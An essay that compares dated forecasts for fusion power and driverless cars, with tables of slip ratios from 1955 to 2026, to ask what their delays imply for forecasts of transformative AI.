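# What missed fusion and driverless-car dates teach about forecasting transformative AI

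## The three technologies and what a timeline forecast claims

Timeline forecasts for transformative AI estimate when AI will change the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who doubt the shorter estimates often point to fusion power and driverless cars. Engineers, executives and governments set dates for both, and many of those dates passed without the promised machine. People joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. The comparison is hard to use without knowing which event the earlier forecasters were predicting and whether the cause of the delay has any counterpart in AI.

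### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as the sun does. The easiest reaction to start on Earth joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together carry 17.6 million electron volts of energy, more than a million times the energy of a typical chemical reaction in a fire. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Contact with anything solid either cools the plasma or vaporizes the solid, so most designs hold the plasma in a magnetic field, usually shaped like a doughnut. Others fire lasers at a small pellet and rely on the fuel fusing before it flies apart. Physicists track progress with the triple product, which is the plasma's density times its temperature times its confinement time (roughly, how long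 it keeps its heat).

Scientific gain is the fusion energy that comes out divided by the heating energy that goes into the fuel. The National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory, pushed it above 1 for the first time on 5 December 2022, with a gain of 1.5, and reached 4.13 in April 2025, according to Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. Engineering gain is a harder test: the electricity that comes out divided by the electricity that the whole plant uses. A plant loses energy when it turns electricity into heating, and loses more when it turns heat back into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, link the two gains with a formula. They count only the electricity sent to the grid, so their break-even point is 0. If one counts the plant's whole output, break-even falls at 1 and the formula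 becomes:

engineering gain = heating efficiency × generating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1)

The "+ 1" is there because the heating energy also comes back out as heat. At the efficiencies Wurzel and Hsu treat as typical, 70% for magnetic heating and 40% for a steam turbine, a magnetic plant breaks even at a scientific gain of about 2.6. Lasers waste far more electricity. At the 10% heating efficiency they expect of a laser plant, break-even needs a scientific gain of 24, and the record shot, with a gain of 4.13, would return about a fifth of the electricity it used.

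A profitable fusion plant needs more than energy break-even. The same survey's rule of thumb is that scientific gain times heating efficiency should be at least 10, which means a scientific gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. The plant would then make roughly four times the electricity it consumes. It would also have to run reliably, satisfy regulators and compete on cost. A laser plant would need to fire about once a second, whereas the National Ignition Facility managed about one shot a day in 2022, according to a plasma physicist's anonymous review of a fusion book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022).

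### Driverless cars

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and its current definitions are in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but a person must watch the road and step in when the system misses something. At level 4 the system does all of the driving and, if a part fails, brings the car to a safe stop without help. Anyone inside is a passenger and may sleep. Level 5 takes away the remaining restrictions, so that the car can go anywhere in its region that a typically skilled driver reasonably could, in any weather that such a driver could manage. (Level 3 drives itself but expects a person to take over on request.)

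Those restrictions are nearly the whole difference between levels 4 and 5. Every level 4 system has an operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, weather, hours and speeds its maker designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades. A forecast of "level 4 by 2020" could therefore be trivial or very bold, depending on the domain, which the forecaster may never have stated.

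Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's car project, operates under such limits. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its cars can handle, with the ability to drive in snowier weather still in development. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had opened freeways to its cars in only five of 13 operating areas before November 2026. That month California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A week later, heavy rain and flooding stopped the Bay Area service altogether (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

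SAE International acknowledges that no complete set of tests could determine a car's automation level, and treats the level as a statement of what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A level 4 car can also receive human help through remote assistance, in which people advise the car from a distance when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For instance, if a car stops in front of a large object, someone can look through its cameras, recognize an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The trip still counts as driverless because the car does the driving.

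### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Researchers have no agreed test for this capability. Transformative AI is defined by its impact rather than its capabilities, so either could arrive without the other. A system that matched people at every cognitive task would change little as long as it cost more than the people it could replace or the law kept it out of most jobs. A narrower system that was extremely good at scientific research might transform the economy and still fail at many things a teenager can do. A date for AGI is therefore not a date for transformative AI, though people often quote one as if it were the other.

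A capability milestone is the first time a system can do something, while a deployment milestone is when the system is in wide use. For fusion, the laser shot of December 2022 was a capability milestone. The deployment milestone would be fusion plants that supply a good share of some country's electricity, and no country has any.

For cars, the gap between demonstration and public service is already decades long. Replying to a reader of his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 conference where Ernst Dickmanns announced that a car had driven itself at 90 kilometers per hour on the autobahn outside Munich. Waymo began taking Dallas riders from an interest list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August, according to its *From the road* (2026). Even then, the Dallas service excluded freeways, the type of road used in the 1987 demonstration.

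Software can move from demonstration to wide use faster. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write fluent prose on request in 2020, and large numbers of people began using such systems about two and a half years later, after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### What a forecast can claim

The simplest and least informative forecast is a single date. "Fusion by 2035" might be a forecaster's best guess, an optimistic target or the earliest date she thinks possible. A median is more precise because it is the date by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A full probability distribution gives even more information, with a probability for every date and for the event never happening.

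The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten gave two points on such a distribution, an 80% chance of fusion by 2035 and 90% by 2040, which leaves 10% for later or never. The reviewer would count fusion as achieved if a machine exceeded a gain of 5, either continuously or at one shot a second, or if somebody sold fusion power commercially. Few of the forecasts that people remember about either technology have such a clear criterion.

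When several experts answer, the forecast also depends on how their answers are combined. Brooks cites a survey of 18 AI experts whose average date for AGI was about 2099, and admits that his own answer, 2200, may have pulled it up. He later wished he had said 2300, which would have raised the average by more than five years (100 divided by 18) without changing the median.

A conditional forecast gives a date that holds only if some condition is met. In the 1970s the US Department of Energy drew up plans that would deliver fusion in 15 to 30 years, depending on the budget, along with a reference plan labeled "fusion never". According to Astral Codex Ten, actual US funding fell below the level in the "never" plan. The missed dates therefore neither refute nor support the forecasts, since nobody found out whether the planned budgets would have been enough.

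Probabilities also need care when an event fails to happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 30% chance and her judgment is good, about three will happen. Somebody can later pick out one of the others and make it look like a blunder, although she said it probably would not happen. If none of the ten happened, that would be evidence that her probabilities were too high, because under her forecasts the chance of that result was 0.7^10, or just under 3%. A single failure can still help to compare forecasters. If a colleague had given the same event a 90% chance, he gave its failure a 10% chance where she gave it 70%, so the failure favors her over him by seven to one.

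The calculation for the run assumes that the events are independent, which is often false in technology. The reviewer notes that the prospects of K-DEMO, a reactor planned in South Korea, depend heavily on ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France. If ITER falls short, several forecasts will fail together and should count as closer to one failure.

The reviewer gave SPARC, a reactor that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in the United States, a 30% chance of success by 2025 and a 70% chance by 2030. SPARC was still under construction at the end of 2025, an outcome to which the reviewer had given 70%, so it is hard to call the forecast wrong. But the chance of success by 2030 now has to be lowered. Of the 70 points of probability that remained, 40 lay between 2026 and 2030, so the chance falls from 70% to 40/70, or about 57%. This reflects only the passage of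 time, not how construction is going.

For forecasts that give a date or a median, the slip ratio is the time the event actually took divided by the time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast. A promise made in 2010 for 2020 and kept in 2030 has a slip ratio of 2. If the event has still not happened at the end of 2026, the case is unfinished, and we know only that the ratio exceeds 1.6. Dropping unfinished cases would make forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the events with the longest delays are the most likely not to have happened yet. The ratio falls below 1 when an event comes early. A reader who commented on the post by Brooks recalled experts saying in 2014 that an AI able to win at the board game Go was at least ten years away. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, which gives a ratio of about 0.2.

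### The argument from fusion and cars

Brooks made an unusually strict comparison with cars. He reasoned that AGI ought to be able to drive a car, so it could not arrive before self-driving cars did. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, was by then saying that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off, and that the experts in the survey were "wildly optimistic".

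The logic is sound if AGI includes driving. But if AGI means AI that can do most cognitive tasks, a system might qualify and still drive poorly, and transformative AI need not drive at all. The date is also less solid than it looks. Another reader quoted Urmson's fuller statement, in which he predicted that small deployments would start within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50. Brooks replied, fairly, that early service in limited areas would not be level 5. But he was using a forecast of deployment to bound when a capability would arrive.

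A more general version of the argument does not depend on whether AGI can drive:

1. Forecasts for fusion and driverless cars came out late.
2. Identifiable causes made them late.
3. Those causes act on AI.
4. So forecasters should lengthen their AI forecasts.

The first premise is complicated because a missed promise, a forecast that depended on funding that never came, and an event given a 30% chance that did not happen are not all late in the same sense. The second premise depends on explaining the delay, and explanations can overlap. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten blames fusion's delay on money, but also explains that researchers had gone as far as they could with medium-sized machines and that no country would pay for a large one alone. Whether the physics or the budget caused that delay depends partly on how we describe it.

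Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if AI forecasters have not already allowed for these causes. A forecaster whose distribution already includes years of regulatory delay would count that delay twice by adding more.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which the carry-over test checks one cause of delay at a time. A cause carries over if it delayed the older technology, is present in AI, and affects the milestone being forecast. Snow, for example, has kept driverless taxis out of some places in winter, but it is no obstacle to a program that drafts contracts, so it fails the second condition.

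The third question can show that what looks like one cause is two. California's freeway ban limits deployment, since Waymo's cars were already driving on those freeways when it took effect. The construction-zone errors that led to the ban are a shortfall in capability. If AI faced only a similar restriction, such as a licensing rule, people might wait years to use a system that already existed, but the date of AGI would not change. A similar shortfall in capability could delay both AGI and its use.

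## Fusion power predictions and their outcomes, 1955 to 2026

The argument from fusion and driverless cars starts from the premise that the forecast dates were too early. Dated fusion forecasts go back to 1955. Most had not come true by late 2026, so the table gives only a minimum slip ratio for them, calculated to that date.

| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Slip ratio |
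|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, physicist | Useful electricity from fusion | 1975 | None yet | over 3.5 |
| 1968 | David Rose, physicist | Fusion on the power grid | 1993 to 2003 | None yet | over 1.6 |
| 2006 | ITER's member governments | First plasma in ITER | 2016 | None yet; now due in 2034 | over 1.9 |
| 2009 | National Ignition Facility | Ignition | September 2012 | December 2022 | 3.9 |
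| 2010 | Ed Moses, the facility's director | "Clean fusion power" | 2020 | None yet | over 1.5 |
| 2010 | Danny Hillis, inventor | An experiment with net fusion energy | End of 2020 | December 2022 | about 1.2 |
| 2014 | Lockheed Martin | Prototype of a compact reactor | 2019 | None shown | over 2.4 |
| 2018 | MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Large high-field magnets | 2021 | Worked in 2021 | about 1.2 |
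| 2018 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | SPARC built | 2025 | About 80% complete; due in 2027 | over 1.1 |
| 2018 | MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems | A power plant | 2033 | Not yet due | |
| 2021 | Helion Energy | Net electricity from a prototype | 2024 | None reported | over 1.5 |
| 2023 | Helion Energy | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | Not yet due | |

Only two of the predicted events have happened. A laser shot achieved ignition, meaning a scientific gain above 1, and a new kind of magnet was tested. Both are steps in physics or engineering, and nobody has sent fusion electricity to a grid.

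Ignition appears twice in the table, with very different slip ratios. When the laboratory finished building its laser, it had three and a half years left to meet its ignition target, but it took almost fourteen. Hillis, betting from outside the laboratory, allowed about a decade and was off by two years. A slip ratio therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the technology. The list also leans towards misses, because people remember bold dates, so its average would probably overstate how late fusion usually is relative to forecasts.

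### Bhabha and Rose

Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy in August 1955. The Indian think tank Gateway House quotes him as predicting that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported the bolder claim that fusion would produce useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought this conservative. Some scientists at the conference found him highly optimistic. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project.

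The forecast's score depends on which of the two versions is used. In a conference speech, the IAEA (2008), the UN's nuclear agency, judged the forecast true "in some sense" because within twenty years physicists had confined plasma at a thousand electron volts in tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped magnetic machines. That is about 12 million degrees, roughly an eighth of what a reactor needs. The verdict is generous, since Bhabha went on to say that his method would solve the world's energy problems forever.

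Twenty years may have sounded cautious in 1955 because fission had moved so fast. Physicists discovered it in 1939, and a Soviet reactor was feeding a grid by 1954. A writer in Modern Power Systems remembers another nuclear spokesman of the time giving about twenty years as the norm for any new technology. The same writer has Bhabha, when a reporter asked him at the next conference how long fusion would now take, answering "Twenty minus two". (The next conference was in 1958, so it should have been minus three.)

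David Rose of MIT was more careful, telling Science News in February 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (Temming, 2018) reprints the item with its headline, "Power within 30 years", although Rose's figures add up to 25 to 35. His forecast assumed that full-scale development would be funded. US budgets later fell below even the "fusion never" plan of 1976, so his miss is weaker evidence about the physics than it looks.

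### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams to heat the inside of a metal can about a centimeter long. X-rays from the walls of the can blast away the surface of a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, which drives the rest of the capsule inward and squeezes the fuel. If the center gets hot and dense enough, helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the fuel around them, and fusion spreads before the capsule flies apart.

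Livermore finished the laser in March 2009 and had until the end of September 2012 to reach ignition. In Livermore's computer simulations, the planned target ignited and released roughly ten times the energy of the laser light. By the deadline, the best actual shots had released a few thousand joules from about 1.7 million joules of light, or around 0.2%, and the pressure at the center had reached less than half of what ignition required. Small ripples on the capsule grew during the implosion and mixed cold shell material into the fuel. Uneven X-rays also squeezed the capsule out of shape. The simulations had understated both effects.

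Over the next decade the researchers reshaped the laser pulse, switched from plastic capsules to diamond ones and raised the laser energy. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 million joules from 1.9 million joules of laser energy, a ratio of 0.7, but the first attempts to repeat it gave much lower yields. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 million joules and the fuel released 3.15 million. In April 2025 a shot released 8.6 million joules from 2.08 million, a gain of 4.13. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion technology institute, said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* in May 2026 that the facility had achieved ignition ten times.

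Reports are often unclear about what these ratios compare. Kaufman, in *‘It’ll take more’*, a July 2026 article for Canary Media, describes the 2021 result as about 70% of the power needed to charge and fire the laser, but the fusion energy released was 70% of the energy in the laser light. Firing the laser takes about 300 million joules of electricity, so the shot released less than 0.5% of the energy the facility used.

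In a 2010 talk hosted by the Long Now Foundation, Ed Moses, then the facility's director, said that a laser fusion engine could produce "clean fusion power this decade". Nobody had ignited a target at that point. Ma also points out that the facility's purpose was to supply data for national security experiments, and that its designers did not aim for the gains a power plant needs.

Hillis, a founder of the foundation, made his bet in the same year and needed only one successful experiment to win, though a strict judge might still dispute the result because he specified "harnessable" energy. Moses's forecast also required a plant that could repeat the experiment continuously. Arianna Gleason, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory, told Gizmodo that a laser plant would have to fire about ten times a second, rather than the one shot a second mentioned earlier, so all the ignition shots that Ma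 counted would run a plant for about one second.

### ITER

ITER's member governments signed their agreement in 2006 and expected first plasma, an initial test of the machine, in 2016. A 2010 schedule moved it to late 2019, and a 2016 schedule moved it to December 2025. In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed beginning research operation in 2034 and using deuterium-tritium fuel from 2039. Each new date put the start nine or ten years away.

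Outsiders expected ITER's most recent delay before the official schedule changed. Banks (2021), in *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s*, expected ITER to start in the late 2020s, although the official date was still 2025.

The move from 2025 to 2034 overstates that delay, however, because the organization also changed what the date refers to. First plasma under the 2016 schedule meant a brief, low-power test of an incomplete machine, while the 2034 start assumes a much more complete one. The fuel date is a fairer comparison, and it moved by four years, from 2035 to 2039. ITER is meant to show a scientific gain well above 1 in a magnetic machine, not to generate electricity. None of the more than 150 tokamaks that Kaufman counts since the 1960s has yet shown such a gain.

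### Private companies

Lockheed Martin, the US defense company, said in October 2014 that it could have a prototype of a compact reactor within five years, and a reactor small enough to fit on a truck within ten. Both dates have passed, and the company has not shown a working prototype.

Helion Energy, a company in Washington State, said in 2021 that its next prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Helion's design needs less fusion gain to reach that goal than a typical magnetic plant because it plans to recover electricity directly from the magnetic field that squeezes its plasma, without a steam turbine. If heating and generation were both 90% efficient, the plant would break even at a scientific gain of about 0.23, compared with 2.6 for a typical magnetic plant (0.9 × 0.9 × 1.23 is about 1). Helion had not reported net electricity by September 2026.

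Helion's next date is harder to meet. In 2023 it agreed to sell Microsoft electricity from its first power plant, which was expected to be online by 2028, according to the Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025). Helion still gave that date in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). It therefore has about two years to demonstrate net electricity and connect a plant. Under a contract like this, the customer normally pays only for power it receives, so the agreement is better evidence of demand than of when the plant will be ready.

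Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has kept closest to its dates. MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*, published in March 2018, described the partners' plan to develop powerful magnets from a new superconducting material within three years, use them in SPARC, and have power plants ready to demonstrate within 15 years. The company soon gave 2025 as the date for finishing SPARC.

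The magnets looked like the riskiest step. In IEEE Spectrum's *Fifteen years to a fusion power plant might be a reach*, Tim Luce, ITER's head of science, said nobody had made magnets of that size and strength from the material. The company tested one successfully in September 2021, about six months late.

SPARC itself is running further behind. In July 2026 the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it was roughly 80% built and expected construction to finish in early to mid-2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion from a new class of institutional investors*. That would give a slip ratio of about 1.2. The construction magazine ENR had put SPARC at about 65% complete in late summer 2025, 15 percentage points lower than 11 months later. At that rate, the last 20 points would take until about October 2027, though these percentages are rough and final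 assembly may go faster or slower.

Finishing SPARC is also a separate milestone from reaching net energy. CFS plans to begin with a low-power first plasma and raise the power step by step (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Shankland works for CFS, but the company's case for reaching a gain of 1 is reasonable, because the design allows for a gain above 10 and relies on decades of data from earlier tokamaks.

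The date for the power plant has barely moved. The 2018 plan allowed 15 years, which put the plant in 2033, and the company still says the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*. But SPARC has slipped, which has cut the planned time between finishing it and demonstrating a plant from eight years to between three and six. If the whole 15-year plan stretched by the same factor of 1.2 as SPARC's schedule, the plant would arrive around 2036.

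### Expectations among researchers

Single forecasts are easy to cherry-pick, but *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) covers 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that gave a number of years until fusion. It fits separate trends to statements about a first demonstration plant and statements about commercial plants. For the demonstration plant, the expected wait rose from 19.3 years in the early 1990s to 28.3 a decade later, stood at 27.8 in the early 2010s, and fell to 17.8 by 2022. The paper concludes that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is technically wrong.

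The evidence is weaker than those decimals suggest, because about a dozen of the entries are versions of the joke that fusion is always decades away. Takeda and colleagues count a 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away as a forecast of 50 years. They count a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote, which mentions the "longstanding quip", as a forecast of 30. They defend this by arguing that authors choose which numbers to repeat, so a repeated number reflects the author's own view. That is hard to accept when an author quotes a number in order to reject it. Takeda and colleagues also record "at least 25 years" as 25, which turns a minimum into a best guess, and they count a 2035 date for a burning plasma as a date for a demonstration plant.

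The statistics have problems too. Straight-line trends through the data slope downward, but neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, slopes at least that steep would occur by chance about 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% for commercial ones. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two slopes, but the next sentence and the regression table give them correctly.) Curved trends fit better, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004.

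The four waiting times are points on the curve for demonstration plants, a parabola that peaks in 2006. A parabola that rises and then falls must fall faster and faster after its peak, so the "accelerating" progress that Takeda and colleagues report is partly a product of the shape they chose. Extended in both directions, the curve gives an expected wait of zero in about 2031 and also in about 1981. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not design a systematic search and may have missed relevant publications.

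If the four numbers are roughly right, adding each wait to its year gives the date that researchers expected at the time, which was about 2011 in 1992, 2030 in 2002, and 2040 in both 2012 and 2022. The expected date slipped by almost 30 years between 1992 and 2012, then did not change over the next decade. That is better news for fusion than the joke implies, but it comes from only ten years of a doubtful curve.

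Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, remembers a different pattern. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), a letter to Physics Today, he recalls that the reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, and 30 years away when they were 30 years old. His account fits the rise in Takeda's curve but conflicts with the later fall. It relies on his memory alone, and he does not list the briefings he is recalling.

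### What fusion companies expect

The Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, has asked its members every year since 2021 when they expect fusion power. In the first survey, as Banks reported, over two-thirds of the companies expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s and 20% expected it in the 2040s or 2050s. In the 2026 survey, 71% expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026).

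Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) treats the difference as growing confidence, but too few companies answered to support that. Only 23 did so in 2021 (the article gives 35, which was the number known to exist), so each answer counted for more than four percentage points. In 2026, 56 companies answered.

The surveys in between also show no steady rise. In 2024, 89% of 45 companies expected fusion electricity on the grid by the end of the 2030s, according to the American Nuclear Society's *FIA publishes snapshot in time fusion industry report*. A year later, Jones (2025), in *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*, reported that over three-quarters of 53 companies expected the same, with more than half expecting to deliver power in the early 2030s. The mix of companies changes each year, and the question may have changed too, which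 would matter because predicting that one's own company will deliver power is a stronger claim than predicting that some company will.

The surveys show that most companies have kept the 2030s as their target for five years, whereas ITER's 2006 schedule had slipped by three years after the same amount of time. But a target of a whole decade can't be missed until the end of 2039, and companies that need investors have a reason to name a date soon enough to keep them interested. In September 2026, Mumgaard told a G20 meeting to avoid "the fallacy that the past is prologue", arguing that better computing, materials and AI have sped up engineering, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). SPARC's progress gives his argument some support, although the machine has not yet run.

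A successful SPARC would not solve some of the problems that the same companies named in the 2026 survey. Of those companies, 57% named materials that can withstand neutrons as a main longer-term challenge, 52% named power efficiency, and 52% named making enough tritium. A commercial plant would have to breed, extract and recycle its own tritium at rates that, as Gleason told Gizmodo, nobody has demonstrated.

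## Driverless-car predictions and their outcomes, 2012 to 2026

Most driverless-car forecasts were for only two to five years ahead, so nearly all of their target dates have passed. The table gives slip ratios calculated as for fusion, using early December 2026 as the end date for events that have not happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave dates before which he thought an event would not happen, so a ratio below 1 on his forecasts means he was too pessimistic.

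| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | October 2020, near Phoenix | 1.6 |
| 2015 | Google | Driverless cars in commercial use | 2020 | October 2020, near Phoenix | about 1 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | "Complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | None yet | over 5.4 |
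| 2016 | Elon Musk | Owners can summon a car from across the country | January 2018 | None yet | over 5.4 |
| 2016 | BMW | Fully automated cars in series production | 2021 | None yet | over 1.8 |
| 2016 | Ford | Level 4 cars in a taxi service, in high volume | 2021 | None yet | over 1.9 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | June 2022, San Francisco; since closed | 2.2 |
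| 2018 | Waymo | Order for up to 62,000 minivans | No date | About 4,000 cars, none of them minivans | |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | February 2026 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | The same in 50 of the 100 biggest | Not before 2028 | 15 cities | |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | Free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major city | Not before 2032 | 2024, San Francisco (he disputes it) | about 0.5 |
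| 2019 | Elon Musk | A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None that year; a small service since 2025 | over 4.4 |
| 2019 | Chris Urmson, former head of Google's car project | Small deployments, then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years | 2024 for the first part | Small deployments from 2020 | under 1 for the first part |
| 2025 | Elon Musk | Tesla robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | None yet | over 3 |
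| 2026 | Waymo | One million rides a week | End of 2026 | Not yet due | |

### Google and the carmakers

In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on driverless cars, Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, began giving the public rides around Phoenix in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. Brin was on time if those rides count, but three years late if the driver's seat has to be empty.

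*Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that Google also hoped to commercialize its cars by 2020. Waymo just about met that date when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020.

Waymo was much further off on the size of its service. In March 2018 it announced an order for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which it said would be enough for a million trips a day. On 31 May Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, recalls his excitement as a reporter who thought large-scale commercial use was close, and compares the mood in AI in 2025 with the mood in 2018. Waymo retired its minivans in 2023. In July 2026 its US fleet was about 4,000 cars, according to NeuronFeed, and its target for the end of the year was a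 million trips a week. The minivan order committed Waymo to very little because it was for "up to" 62,000, so, like Helion's contract with Microsoft, it is better evidence of what the company hoped for than of its schedule.

In July 2016 BMW said it would have fully automated driving in series production by 2021. A month later Ford promised to have level 4 cars with no steering wheel or pedals working as taxis in high volume, also by 2021. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019. Neither BMW nor Ford has delivered, and in 2022 Ford shut down the venture that was developing its system. GM's subsidiary Cruise started a driverless taxi service about two and a half years late.

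*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a chart of twenty predictions about driverless cars by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none came true. He does not consider a taxi service self-driving if people can help the cars remotely, so some executives might dispute that count.

### Musk's dates

In September 2014, Musk said the technology for a fully autonomous car would be ready in five or six years, which meant 2019 or 2020. In December 2015, he moved the date up to the end of 2017, telling Korosec that Tesla would have the technology in about two years. He meant a car less likely to crash than a human driver. He expected regulators to take another year to approve it, or five years or more in some places. Regulatory delay can't explain the miss, because his two-year estimate didn't include it.

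He also knew the difficulty that later held the cars back. In the same interview he said that demonstrations are easy, production software is hard, and a car would have to deal with billions of odd situations. He still thought it "a much easier problem than people think it is".

In January 2016 Elon Musk predicted that within two years an owner could summon a car from across the country, and that it would charge itself along the way. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes the tweet and his July 2025 claim that about half the US population would probably have autonomous ride-hailing by the end of that year.

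In April 2019, Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Hudson Labs (2026), which makes software for investment research, has scored the public predictions he has made about Tesla since February 2019. It lists eleven about self-driving or robotaxis between then and January 2021, and ten of them failed. The other correctly gave the release date of a test version of the self-driving software, eight days in advance.

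Musk is optimistic about most things, so his missed driverless-car dates partly reflect his optimism rather than the technology. His other misses vary widely. In July 2019 he said Tesla would probably have a European factory running in 2021, and it opened in March 2022, a slip ratio of about 1.1. In November 2019 he said the Cybertruck would enter production in late 2021, and it reached customers two years late, a ratio of about 1.9. In April 2020 he aimed for 1,000 Solar Roofs a week by the end of that year, but Tesla's best quarter up to early 2023 averaged about 32 a week. We can't tell from his record alone how much of the delay to driverless cars is due to the technology. The missed dates at BMW and Ford are better evidence on that.

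### From Phoenix to fifteen cities

Cruise began carrying members of the public without a driver in San Francisco in early 2022, when Waymo's only driverless service was around Phoenix, and started charging for rides that June. Brooks credits Cruise with the first regular driverless service in the downtown of a major city, using an app anyone could download. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise was not open about the dragging, and California suspended its permits. GM halted the service less than two years after it began and closed it for good in December 2024.

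Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. In 2025 it added Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber and may or may not get a Waymo. It had taken almost five years to go from one city to five. It then added ten more between January and September 2026:

- Miami in January, according to EVMagz
- Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on 24 February
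- Nashville on 7 April
- Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, which brought the total to 14 according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026)
- Las Vegas on 14 September, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*

Waymo's robotaxi service reached its tenth U.S. city on 24 February 2026 (Associated Press, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). Only invited riders could then use the service in the four new cities.

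If a city counts only once anyone can download the app and ride, Waymo reached ten cities later. It opened Miami and Orlando to everyone on 15 April, Dallas on 4 August and Houston on 20 August, which made nine with the five older cities. If Nashville was also open to everyone by then, Waymo reached ten on 20 August. Otherwise it did so on 14 October, when it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone. This definition moves the date six to eight months later than February, but February is the better match for a forecast about when members of the public could first ride.

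Counting cities also makes the service look more widely spread than it is. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city at the start of September. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. Houston and Orlando had just over 50 each, and Denver a few dozen. The three cities where the service had run longest held about 70% of the cars.

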